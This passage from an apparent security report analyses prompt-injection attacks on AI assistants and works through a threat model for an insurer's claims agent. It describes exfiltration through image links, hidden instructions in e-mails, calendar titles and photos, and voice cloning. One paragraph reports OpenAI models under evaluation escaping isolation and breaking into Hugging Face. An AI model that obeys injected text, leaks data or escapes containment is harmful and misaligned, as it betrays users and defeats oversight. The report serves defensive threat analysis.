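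The e-mail also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The attack could have leaked anything in the model's context, including the conversation and retrieved files. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the e-mail for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

EchoLeak was a demonstration against a real product, which is what Reddy and Gujral mean by calling it a "real-world" exploit. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, and the vulnerability record published by GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none".

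The record also contains two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both describe a remote attack that needs no account and no action by the user. But Microsoft judged that the flaw affected resources beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some data, while the database's analysts judged that it did neither. Whether the flaw affected other resources depends on where the trust boundary is drawn, and specifically on whether Copilot and the files it reads count as one system.

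Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. Excluding those messages protects the boundary better, but Copilot might, for example, leave a supplier's new delivery date out of an answer.

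One failed assumption was probably that only employees could instruct Copilot because only employees could open it. Another was that a request to one of Microsoft's own services would stay with Microsoft. A data flow diagram could have revealed the second mistake if it had shown the arrow from the Teams service to the rest of the internet. A more robust model might have ignored the e-mail, but the route through Teams would still have been open.

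### Earlier and later leaks through e-mail

Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 in which a phishing e-mail made Copilot collect private data and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The attack required the user to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim Security found EchoLeak, which needed no click.

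Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that he had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. He attributes them to the lethal trifecta. stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw, from October 2025, that could disclose information over a network. The short description doesn't identify the entry point, so the flaw may not have involved an e-mail.

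*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, in which ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, connected to a Gmail account, could follow hidden instructions in an e-mail and visit a web address containing private data. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might have no record of it. A list of approved sites in the browser, such as Copilot's, wouldn't cover this route. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, with no evidence of an attack on the public.

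### Calendar invitations and Google's Gemini

Google's Gemini assistants can read a user's mail and calendar, control home devices and, on Android phones, open other applications. A central model plans each task and assigns the parts to specialised agents, such as a calendar agent and a home agent. As a safeguard, only the central model can start an agent, and each agent keeps its working context private and returns only its output.

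In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that the output alone could carry an attack. Their main entry point was the title of a calendar invitation, though an e-mail's subject line or a shared file's name could also work. The attacker needed the victim's e-mail address, and the victim's calendar had to display the invitation automatically, which depends on its settings and sometimes on whether the victim knows the sender.

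When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the calendar agent returned their titles, which put the hostile title in the central model's context. In several demonstrations, that title contained an instruction to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then use another agent. The central model called that agent itself, so the rule against agents starting each other didn't prevent the call.

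In this way the researchers opened a window, turned on a boiler and started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. They also deleted an appointment and sent the titles of private meetings to an outside server. In another test, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. The hostile input was always text, but the harm could involve audio, video or physical devices. A team therefore can't tell from the input modality which outputs it needs to protect.

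These were demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts. Their 14 attack scenarios include disinformation, for which they cite someone else's demonstration, and a worm, which they describe only as a possible extension.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injections. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products.

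The claim that repairs can greatly reduce the risk is less certain than the attacks themselves. Nassi and colleagues estimate likelihood by averaging six factors, each scored from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest): equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and the user's involvement. For most of the original attacks, their descriptions give

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

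which they class as "very likely". For a system with the defences they recommend, they estimate

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17,

which is "unlikely", but only just, because that class ends at 1.2. If any one factor were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and the six threats that they rate as medium risks would become high risks again. The scores also measure how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it. The researchers estimated the second set without attacking a repaired product.

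Another firm, Miggo Security, soon found a new way to attack Gemini through the calendar. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the firm put instructions in an invitation's description instead of its title. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Gemini then created a new event containing summaries of the victim's private meetings, which the attacker could read. Google has since mitigated this flaw too. Because the calendar was both the source of the instructions and the sink for the stolen data, checking outgoing web addresses wouldn't have stopped the attack.

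The original design seems to have relied on isolating the agents to contain hostile text. Isolation kept their working contexts separate, but the central model still received their outputs, which could include text written by a stranger. On the diagram, the arrow from the calendar agent to the central model needs to be labelled untrusted, like the invitation.

### ChatGPhish and the trusted chat window

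*ChatGPhish*, by the security company Permiso, describes an attack that doesn't require access to the victim's mail or files. It involves a feature that lets someone reading a page in the Firefox browser ask ChatGPT to summarise it. The browser passes the page's content to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's website displays the reply. This setup is closest to the retrieval-connected pattern, although the user chooses the page and there is no search. Permiso stresses that the fault isn't in Firefox.

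The attacker starts by adding text to a web page. Permiso tested this with a project description on GitHub, and then with an ordinary page on its own site to rule out a problem specific to GitHub. The hostile text passed from the page into the prompt, and the model wrote a genuine summary followed by the attacker's message. The chat window then made the attacker's links clickable and loaded the attacker's images.

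Permiso demonstrated four effects:

- *Tracking.* Loading an image gave the attacker's server the reader's internet address, the type of browser and the time of the reply.
- *Phishing links.* A link from the page appeared in the reply without any label showing where it came from.
- *False alerts.* The reply included a warning about a new device on the user's account, in the assistant's usual formatting.
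- *QR codes.* A reader who scanned the code with a phone would open the attacker's site without first seeing its address on the computer, where a browser or password manager might have flagged it.

These were also demonstrations, and Permiso gives no success rate or count of victims. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) notes that the flaw doesn't compromise ChatGPT itself. The demonstrated tracking revealed much less than EchoLeak could have, because the image address contained none of the user's files or conversation. For the same reason, OpenAI's Safe Url control might not have stopped it.

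It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Permiso first reported it on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce it. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which the disclosure programme first classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso published its research on 29 May, and its timeline doesn't include a fix. According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), the technology news site The Register reproduced the behaviour the same day.

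The reports' titles describe unsafe rendering and data leakage, but much of the harm depends on a person believing a message. A team that looks only for stolen data or unauthorised tool calls could reasonably conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The failed assumption was that readers could tell the assistant's words from text that came from the page. Designers could show links from a summarised page in a separate, labelled area and load its images only when the user asks. A false alert in plain text could still get through, so account warnings should appear only in a part of the interface that the model can't write to.

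### Grok and the people in the pictures

The abuse of Grok's image editing from late 2025 harmed real people. xAI developed Grok as a general chatbot, but the social network X also built a version into its platform. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* points out that this gave a much wider audience access to Grok's ability to make deepfakes. In this report's terms, Grok on X was a model embedded in a product suite, and its users could immediately publish the results to other people.

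Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes users prompting Grok to remove the clothes from pictures of women and children. Users only had to submit a photo and a request, as they would for any other edit. They did not have to steal a password, hide an instruction or break into another system. The altered pictures then spread on X, and the people in them had not agreed to the editing or the sharing.

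Belanger (2026) reports in *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* that Grok generated thousands of sexualised images of women and children. *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reproduces a BBC report in which Daisy Dixon says she felt "humiliated" after people repeatedly used Grok to undress her in images. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked the tool.

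The UK regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026 over the risk of sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Two days later, after the harm had occurred, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X said the tool would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. If the restriction depends on the user's location, it may leave a gap, because the person in the photo may live in a country with stricter laws.

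Limiting new edits doesn't remove pictures that users had already made, so those needed a different response. Ofcom is therefore also examining whether X took down illegal content quickly once it knew about it. Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI separately as Grok's provider. The threat model has to assign controls to both companies, because xAI can change what Grok generates and X can change what its network distributes.

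The mistake seems to have been assuming that the people who need protection are the product's users. The people in the photos had no account setting or approval step that let them refuse, and some may never have used Grok. A diagram could show each of them as an outside party, with one arrow for the photo going in and another for the published result.

The timing of X's risk assessment may also have been a problem. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) says Ofcom will examine whether X updated the assessment before making any significant change to the service. Adding an image editor to a social network is the kind of change for which AWS recommends revisiting the threat model. An open investigation doesn't establish that X failed to update its assessment.

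### An agent without an outside attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models took "dangerous actions that no human directed". A threat model must therefore allow for unauthorised actions that originate with the agent itself, as well as those that an outsider causes by injecting instructions. An independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

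### Comparing the cases

| Case | Type of case | Input that caused harm | Harmful output | Integration pattern | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Text in an e-mail | Text containing an image address, which the browser fetched | Embedded in an office suite, with retrieval | Only employees can instruct the assistant |
| Gemini invitations | Demonstration | Text in a calendar title | Text, speech and actions, including live video | Agent | Isolated agents contain hostile text |
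| ChatGPhish | Demonstration | Text on a web page | Text, links and images in a reply | Closest to retrieval-connected | Readers can tell the page's words from the assistant's |
| Grok image editing | Real abuse | A photo and a typed request | An edited picture | Embedded in a social network | The people to protect are the users |

The three injections all began with text, but their effects depended on how the product used the model's output. The Grok case differs most from the others because the attacker was the user and the model was performing its normal function.

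The table can't show which integration pattern is the most dangerous. Researchers and journalists chose these cases because something went wrong, and nobody has published a comparable set of products that resisted the same attacks. Researchers also rarely report how many of their attempts failed. EchoLeak and ChatGPhish were publicised by companies that sell security products, which have a reason to choose well-known targets and striking effects, although that doesn't make their findings false.

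EchoLeak is one case, but it is enough to show that restricting who can open an assistant doesn't restrict who can influence it. It can't show how often other office assistants have the same flaw, or whether Microsoft's repair would stop a differently worded e-mail. Answering those questions would require repeated tests on several products before and after their repairs.

None of the four cases used a recording or video as the hostile input, but this is weak evidence that those inputs are safer. If researchers tested 50 products with text and two with audio, and every test had the same 10% chance of success, they would expect five successful text attacks but have an 81% chance of finding no successful audio attack. Chen and colleagues' altered recordings worked on commercial voice agents, but the researchers sent them directly to the services. A case report comparable to EchoLeak would have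 to trace a recording through a finished product, such as a meeting assistant, from the microphone or uploaded file to the data or tool it reached.

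## A worked threat model: one insurance assistant in four architectures

Suppose a British motor insurer wants an AI assistant for claims. Customers can type messages, send photos of the damage, phone, or upload dashcam video. The assistant answers in text or speech. The task is realistic. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) describes fine-tuning a language model on labelled photos of damaged cars. The model classified damage about as well as traditional models and could also tell minor damage to a side window from a shattered windscreen.

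The insurer compares four versions, each of which keeps the connections of the version before:

1. The *chat page* gives general advice and has no access to other data.
2. The *policy assistant* also searches the policy wordings and the customer's own schedule, the document that lists the car, the address and the cover.
3. The *office assistant* also works inside the mail and claims software that the insurer's claims handlers use. It can read anything the handler can open, write notes in claim files and draft e-mails, but only the handler can send them.
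4. The *payment agent* can also approve payments of up to £2,000 by itself. It passes larger ones to a handler.

AWS would say the payment agent has supervised agency for small payments, because it acts alone within set limits, and prescribed agency for large payments, because a person approves each one. All figures about this insurer are illustrative.

### Drawing the four versions

The insurer buys a closed model and doesn't fine-tune it. In every version, ordinary software shrinks the photos, takes one frame a second from each video clip and transcribes its soundtrack. The model receives a caller's voice directly, while a safety filter checks a separate transcript. Prompt assembly adds the insurer's instructions, and the reply goes to a chat window or over the phone. The table shows what each version adds to this diagram.

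| Part of the diagram | Chat page | Policy assistant | Office assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | Conversion, prompt assembly, model, filter, chat window | Login check, document search | Mail reader, claim-file reader, note writer, e-mail drafter | Payment approval, editor for bank details |
| Stores | Conversation log | Policy wordings, customers' schedules | Mailboxes, claim files | Bank details, payment records |
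| Trust boundaries | Between the customer and the service, and between uploads and instructions | Between one customer's documents and another's | Between outside senders and staff, and between one claim and another | Between the agent and the payment software |
| Untrusted sources | Customers' messages, photos, calls and clips | None, because only staff can add policy wordings | E-mails and attachments from garages, solicitors and other drivers | Requests to change bank details |
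| Sinks | Text and spoken replies, linked pictures | None, but replies can now contain policy details | Claim notes, draft e-mails | Payments, changes to bank details |

The office assistant adds the most untrusted sources. In the architectures before it, an outsider needs a customer to pass content on to the assistant, but anyone can e-mail a claims handler.

### One hostile photo in four versions

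A customer scrapes another car in a car park. The other driver sends her a photo of his dented door, with faint lettering in the shadow under the car. The lettering contains instructions for the assistant to give his phone number as the insurer's claims line, put any personal details it has into the URL of a linked image, and approve his claim for the highest amount it can. She doesn't notice the lettering and passes the photo to the assistant. We assume the model follows the instructions whenever it can.

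On the chat page, she follows the reply's instruction to ring the other driver's number and reads out her card details to someone she takes for a claims handler. The linked picture could also reveal what she has typed, but the model has no other information about her.

The policy assistant's prompt also contains her schedule. If the chat window loads the linked picture, the driver's server receives her name, home address and registration number.

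With the office assistant, the photo reaches a handler by e-mail, and the handler asks for a summary of all open claims. The prompt then contains other people's claim files, some with injury reports. If the handler has 80 open claims, one linked picture could expose details about 80 people. The assistant might also write a note saying that an engineer has confirmed the damage, and that note would stay in the file even if someone deleted the photo.

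The payment agent approves £2,000 for a £300 dent. The payment looks routine because the driver was in a real collision and the insurer owes him money. He can also reuse the lettering in another claim or sell it.

Blocking linked pictures from outside sites would prevent the leaks in all four versions, but not the false phone number, the false note or the payment. The insurer can't simply remove the payment route, because it built that route for people in this driver's position.

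A real model would sometimes ignore the lettering, and its resistance might vary between versions of the assistant. In Anthropic's tests, the same model's resistance differed greatly between coding, operating a screen and browsing. The insurer should therefore test the photo on each version.

### Threats and controls

AWS writes each threat as a sentence that names the attacker, what the attacker needs, what the attacker does, the result and the asset harmed. For the payment agent, one such sentence would be "A driver who can add a photo to a claim can hide instructions in the photo, which leads the agent to approve an inflated payment and costs the insurer money." Written threats can also help people judge whether an analysis has covered enough. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite research by Mbaka and colleagues suggesting that descriptions of the system and its threats are sometimes more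 useful for this than data flow diagrams.

For each threat, AWS recommends at least one control to prevent it and one to detect it. The table lists three threats for each version, most serious first.

| Version | Threat | Attacker | Prevention | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page | A photo makes the reply give a false claims number | Other driver | Show the real number outside the reply | Flag replies with unknown numbers |
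| Chat page | The assistant gives bad safety advice after a crash | None | Use fixed text for emergencies | Review a sample of conversations |
| Chat page | A fraudster tries out fake photos until one seems convincing | Customer or outsider | Don't comment on whether a photo looks genuine | Flag repeated uploads of similar photos |
| Policy assistant | A photo leaks policy details through a linked picture | Other driver | Load no outside pictures | Log blocked requests |
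| Policy assistant | A customer obtains someone else's schedule | Customer | Check the login before searching | Plant false schedules and watch for searches that return them |
| Policy assistant | The assistant promises cover that the policy excludes | None | Show the clause beside the answer | Check answers that lead to complaints |
| Office assistant | A photo or e-mail exposes other people's claims | Other driver or garage | Open one claim at a time | Flag prompts that mix claims |
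| Office assistant | A false note misleads later readers | Other driver or garage | Label the assistant's notes with their source | Compare notes with original documents |
| Office assistant | A handler trusts a summary of a generated photo | Customer | Show evidence from outside the photo | Inspect a random sample of cars |
| Payment agent | A photo makes the agent approve false claims | Other driver or organised group | Enforce limits in the payment software | Flag claims with similar photos |
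| Payment agent | A genuine customer exaggerates damage with a generated photo | Customer | Pay for completed repairs, not for photos | Inspect a random sample of cars |
| Payment agent | A caller with a cloned voice changes the bank details | Impostor | Require approval in the customer's app | Notify the customer's existing phone and e-mail address |

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* notes that when several customers share a search system, an attacker may be able to infer what is in other people's documents despite authentication controls. Keeping each customer's schedules in a separate store would be safer than filtering one shared store.

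The payment software should enforce the £2,000 limit and refuse a request from the model for £2,001, whatever reason comes with it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that the receiving system authorise each action instead of leaving the decision to the model. AWS similarly argues that developers can instruct a model to respect limits, but the model cannot reliably enforce them.

AWS suggests that when the agent passes a larger payment to a handler, the agent should explain what it tried, why it is uncertain and what it recommends. This saves the handler from starting again, but a hostile photo could influence the explanation too. The handler's screen should therefore also show the original photo and the amount, both taken directly from the claims software.

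### Genuine customers with generated photos

A customer can exaggerate a claim without hiding any instructions for the model. The policy, the collision and the customer's identity can all be genuine, and only the extra damage is false. The model then describes the photo correctly, but the insurer pays too much.

British insurers already report such fraud. Aviva (2026) has received a growing number of claims with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, particularly for motor insurance. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* describes a photo of a damaged car that someone edited to show a different number plate so they could claim twice. In a survey for Admiral, 13% of people admitted inflating an insurance claim. Verisk's *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026) found that 36% of consumers surveyed would consider altering a claim image or document. However, Verisk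 sells products to insurers, and people who would consider fraud may not commit it.

The amount of money involved is much less certain. Aviva detected £233 million in suspected claims fraud in 2025, but it doesn't say how much of that involved AI. OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, nevertheless attributes more than £230 million in fraudulent claims to AI fakes.

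Automatic payment could attract this kind of fraud. Habertürk's *Yapay zeka ile sigorta dolandırıcılığı* reports that fraudsters in Turkey favour fake glass damage because insurers pay small claims quickly from photos. FraudFlow, which sells detection software, told the newspaper that it had found 39 suspicious files worth about 6.5 million lira in total. A £2,000 limit would reduce the loss from each claim, but fraudsters would also learn from it how much to ask for.

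Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025) warn in *Accidents that never happened* that even highly trained experts struggle to identify manipulated images. Software might do better, but false alarms would still be common. Suppose 100 of 10,000 monthly claims contain a fake photo, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but flags 5% of genuine claims. It would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine claims, so only about 15% of flagged claims would be fraudulent. The detector would be accurate enough for choosing which cars to inspect, but not for rejecting claims.

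Evidence from outside the photo is more useful. PTOLEMUS's *Telematics data is the one piece of claims evidence AI cannot fabricate* (2026) recommends data that the car recorded before the customer made the claim. A sudden stop at the time and place the customer gave supports their account of a collision. The data can't show whether the collision cracked a headlight, so the insurer would still need a garage to inspect the car. The garage may be dishonest too, since Aviva reports that professionals sometimes help to inflate claims.

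### The payment agent with a photo, a call and a clip

The payment agent and its £2,000 limit stay the same here, but the input changes. A photo mainly affects the agent's estimate of the damage. A call can affect how it identifies the person asking for money, and a video clip can affect its assessment of who caused the accident.

If the other driver phones and reads his instructions aloud, they appear in the transcript, where a text filter has a chance of catching them. He would probably do better to clone the customer's voice and ask the agent to send her repair money to a new account. A scan for hidden writing would not catch that request, so the insurer needs a second factor, such as approval in her app.

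A live call also leaves little time for checks before the agent replies. But the insurer can pay later, so the slower checks should delay the payment instead of the conversation. Microsoft points out that models perform unevenly across dialects, so even without an attacker, a misheard bank account number could send money to the wrong person. Typing the number into the app avoids both problems.

In a clip, the driver could put the lettering on a sign that stays in view for several seconds. He could also cut out the moment when he drove through a red light, and the agent would then judge the accident from incomplete evidence. Even an unedited clip can mislead the agent, because at one frame a second, an impact that lasts a fifth of a second has an 80% chance of falling between two frames.

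The insurer could find the impact by its sound in the soundtrack, then add every frame from the surrounding two seconds. For a one-minute clip, that would raise the total from 60 frames to about 120. The insurer should also ask for the original file and have a person decide disputed cases, since extra frames can't restore a scene that someone has removed.

Refusing all clips would be a mistake because video can also expose fraud. In one Admiral case, dashcam footage showed that nobody was in a car whose supposed occupants were claiming for injuries. Aviva describes claims worth £470,000 that failed after video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene.

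The next table combines the four inputs with the four versions. The last column lists the controls for each input, and the bottom row lists the controls for each connection.

| Input | Chat page | Policy assistant | Office assistant | Payment agent | Controls for the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed message | A user obtains instructions for faking a claim | A customer asks for someone else's schedule | An e-mail plants a false note | An e-mail requests payment to a new account | Remove invisible characters and label the sender |
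| Photo | The reply contains a false claims number | Policy details leak through a linked picture | Other people's claims leak | The agent pays for invented damage | Scan the shrunken copy for writing, and confirm the damage by other means |
| Call | Background speech changes the advice | An impostor hears the customer's policy details | An impostor's statement enters the file as the customer's | An impostor redirects a payment | Require a second factor and confirm details in writing |
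| Clip | Long uploads run up costs | The assistant misses the impact and cites the wrong clause | The summary leaves out the collision | The agent pays the driver who caused the accident | Limit the length, request the original and add frames near the impact |
| **Controls for the connection** | Show emergency advice and the claims number outside the reply | Check the login before searching, and load no outside pictures | Open one claim at a time, and let only people send e-mail | Enforce limits and delays in the payment software | |

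The insurer can mostly manage with eight groups of controls, one for each input and one for each connection, instead of 16 separate sets. The two kinds aren't completely independent, so the team still has to check each combination for a control that relies on the same channel as the attack. For example, approving a payment by phone might be reasonable after a typed request but not after a suspicious call.

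### Ranking the payment agent's threats

For each threat, the expected monthly loss is

attempts × chance of success × loss per success.

The insurer handles 10,000 claims a month. The last column shows a hypothetical bad week, in which a successful method spreads before anyone notices. All the figures are illustrative, and the video experiments give no rate for attacks on payment agents.

| Threat | Attempts a month | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss | Loss in a bad week |
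|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's generated photo | 100 | 50% | £800 | £40,000 | £50,000 (125 attempts) |
| Edited clip | 10 | 40% | £2,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 (20 attempts) |
| Caller with a cloned voice | 5 | 30% | £2,000 | £3,000 | £30,000 (50 attempts) |
| Instructions hidden in a photo | 4 | 5% | £2,000 | £400 | £240,000 (200 attempts, 60% successful) |

Generated photos cause the largest expected loss, even if the insurer has overestimated the number of attempts fourfold. Hidden instructions cause the smallest expected loss but the largest loss in a bad week, because a group that finds effective lettering can copy it into hundreds of claims. This supports Microsoft's advice to prioritise by impact. The insurer should fix the payment limits before launch to contain hidden instructions, and use routine inspections to reduce the steadier losses from generated photos.

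The £2,000 limit keeps the cost of the 120 successful attacks in the bad week to £240,000. According to ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion*, British insurers detected 51,700 motor frauds worth £576 million in 2024, or about £11,100 each. At that average, the same attacks would cost £1.3 million. The average covers many kinds of motor fraud, so it's only a rough guide to what an attacker might claim for a damaged car.

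Financial loss is a poor measure of a threat's severity in the other versions. Exposing 80 people's claims might cost the insurer nothing that month, but it would still be the office assistant's most serious threat because nobody can make the injury reports private again.

### The same assistant under one checklist

Suppose the insurer skips all of this and applies OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications to all four versions. That makes 40 checks, of which 37 have something to examine. The other three are the checks for excessive agency, vector and embedding weaknesses, and data poisoning on the chat page, which has no tools, no document search, and no training or retrieval data of the insurer's own.

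Seven entries are useful for all four versions: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure and improper output handling. The insurer could address some of them once for every version, for example by blocking external images or keeping passwords out of the model's instructions.

Eight of the 12 threats in the earlier table fit at least one entry. The checklist misses four:

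- a fraudster trying out fake photos on the chat page
- a handler trusting a summary of a generated photo
- a customer exaggerating damage to the payment agent
- an impostor changing bank details by phone

In each case someone deceives the insurer while the model works as intended. OWASP's broad definition of prompt injection doesn't really cover a generated dent, because the developer wants the model to describe dents. An entry on excessive agency would at least lead the team to limit payments, which would reduce the loss but not reveal the fraud. STRIDE, an older method, would fill one of the gaps because its spoofing category covers the impostor on the phone.

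The score of eight out of 12 depends on which threats the analyst chose for an invented system, so it is weak evidence of the checklist's coverage elsewhere. The kind of threat the checklist missed is more informative. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out that banks accept images of cheques and employers accept photos of receipts, and a checklist for attacks on models could miss fraud in those systems for the same reason.

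Applying the same controls to all four versions would waste more effort than asking the same questions about each. The chat page doesn't need a payment approval step or separate document stores. An approval window before the office assistant drafts an e-mail would add little, since the handler has to send the message anyway, and it would get staff used to clicking "yes". The insurer could use OWASP's list for every version, apply only the relevant controls, and add a short page on false evidence. That page would cover who could have faked each photo, call or clip and what else confirms it.

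### When to redo the threat model

AWS recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a review. Its examples include new threat intelligence and features that affect authentication, authorisation or logging. For the insurer, the triggers could be:

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The assistant accepts a new kind of input | The conversion steps, sources and input controls |
| The assistant gains a new store, tool or recipient | Every path from an untrusted source to the new part |
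| The payment limit rises from £2,000 to £5,000 | The ranking and the limits, even though the diagram stays the same |
| The supplier replaces the model or changes how it resizes photos | All attack tests |
| The insurer fine-tunes a model on past claims | Poisoning, and leaks of personal data from training |
| Customers can change bank details in a new way | Identity checks and notifications |
| Fraudsters adopt a new method, or an attack nearly succeeds | The estimated number of attempts and the relevant controls |

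The last trigger could be a report from another country. *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Australian insurers believe their defences haven't kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork. A British insurer could respond to such a report by reviewing its inspection rate before its own losses rise.

AWS also turns threats into automated tests and uses the threats to scope penetration tests. The insurer could keep the photo of the dented door as a test file and submit it to all four versions after every model update. It should record separately whether the model followed the lettering and whether the payment software blocked the result, because if an updated model resists the lettering, a broken limit in the payment software could go unnoticed.
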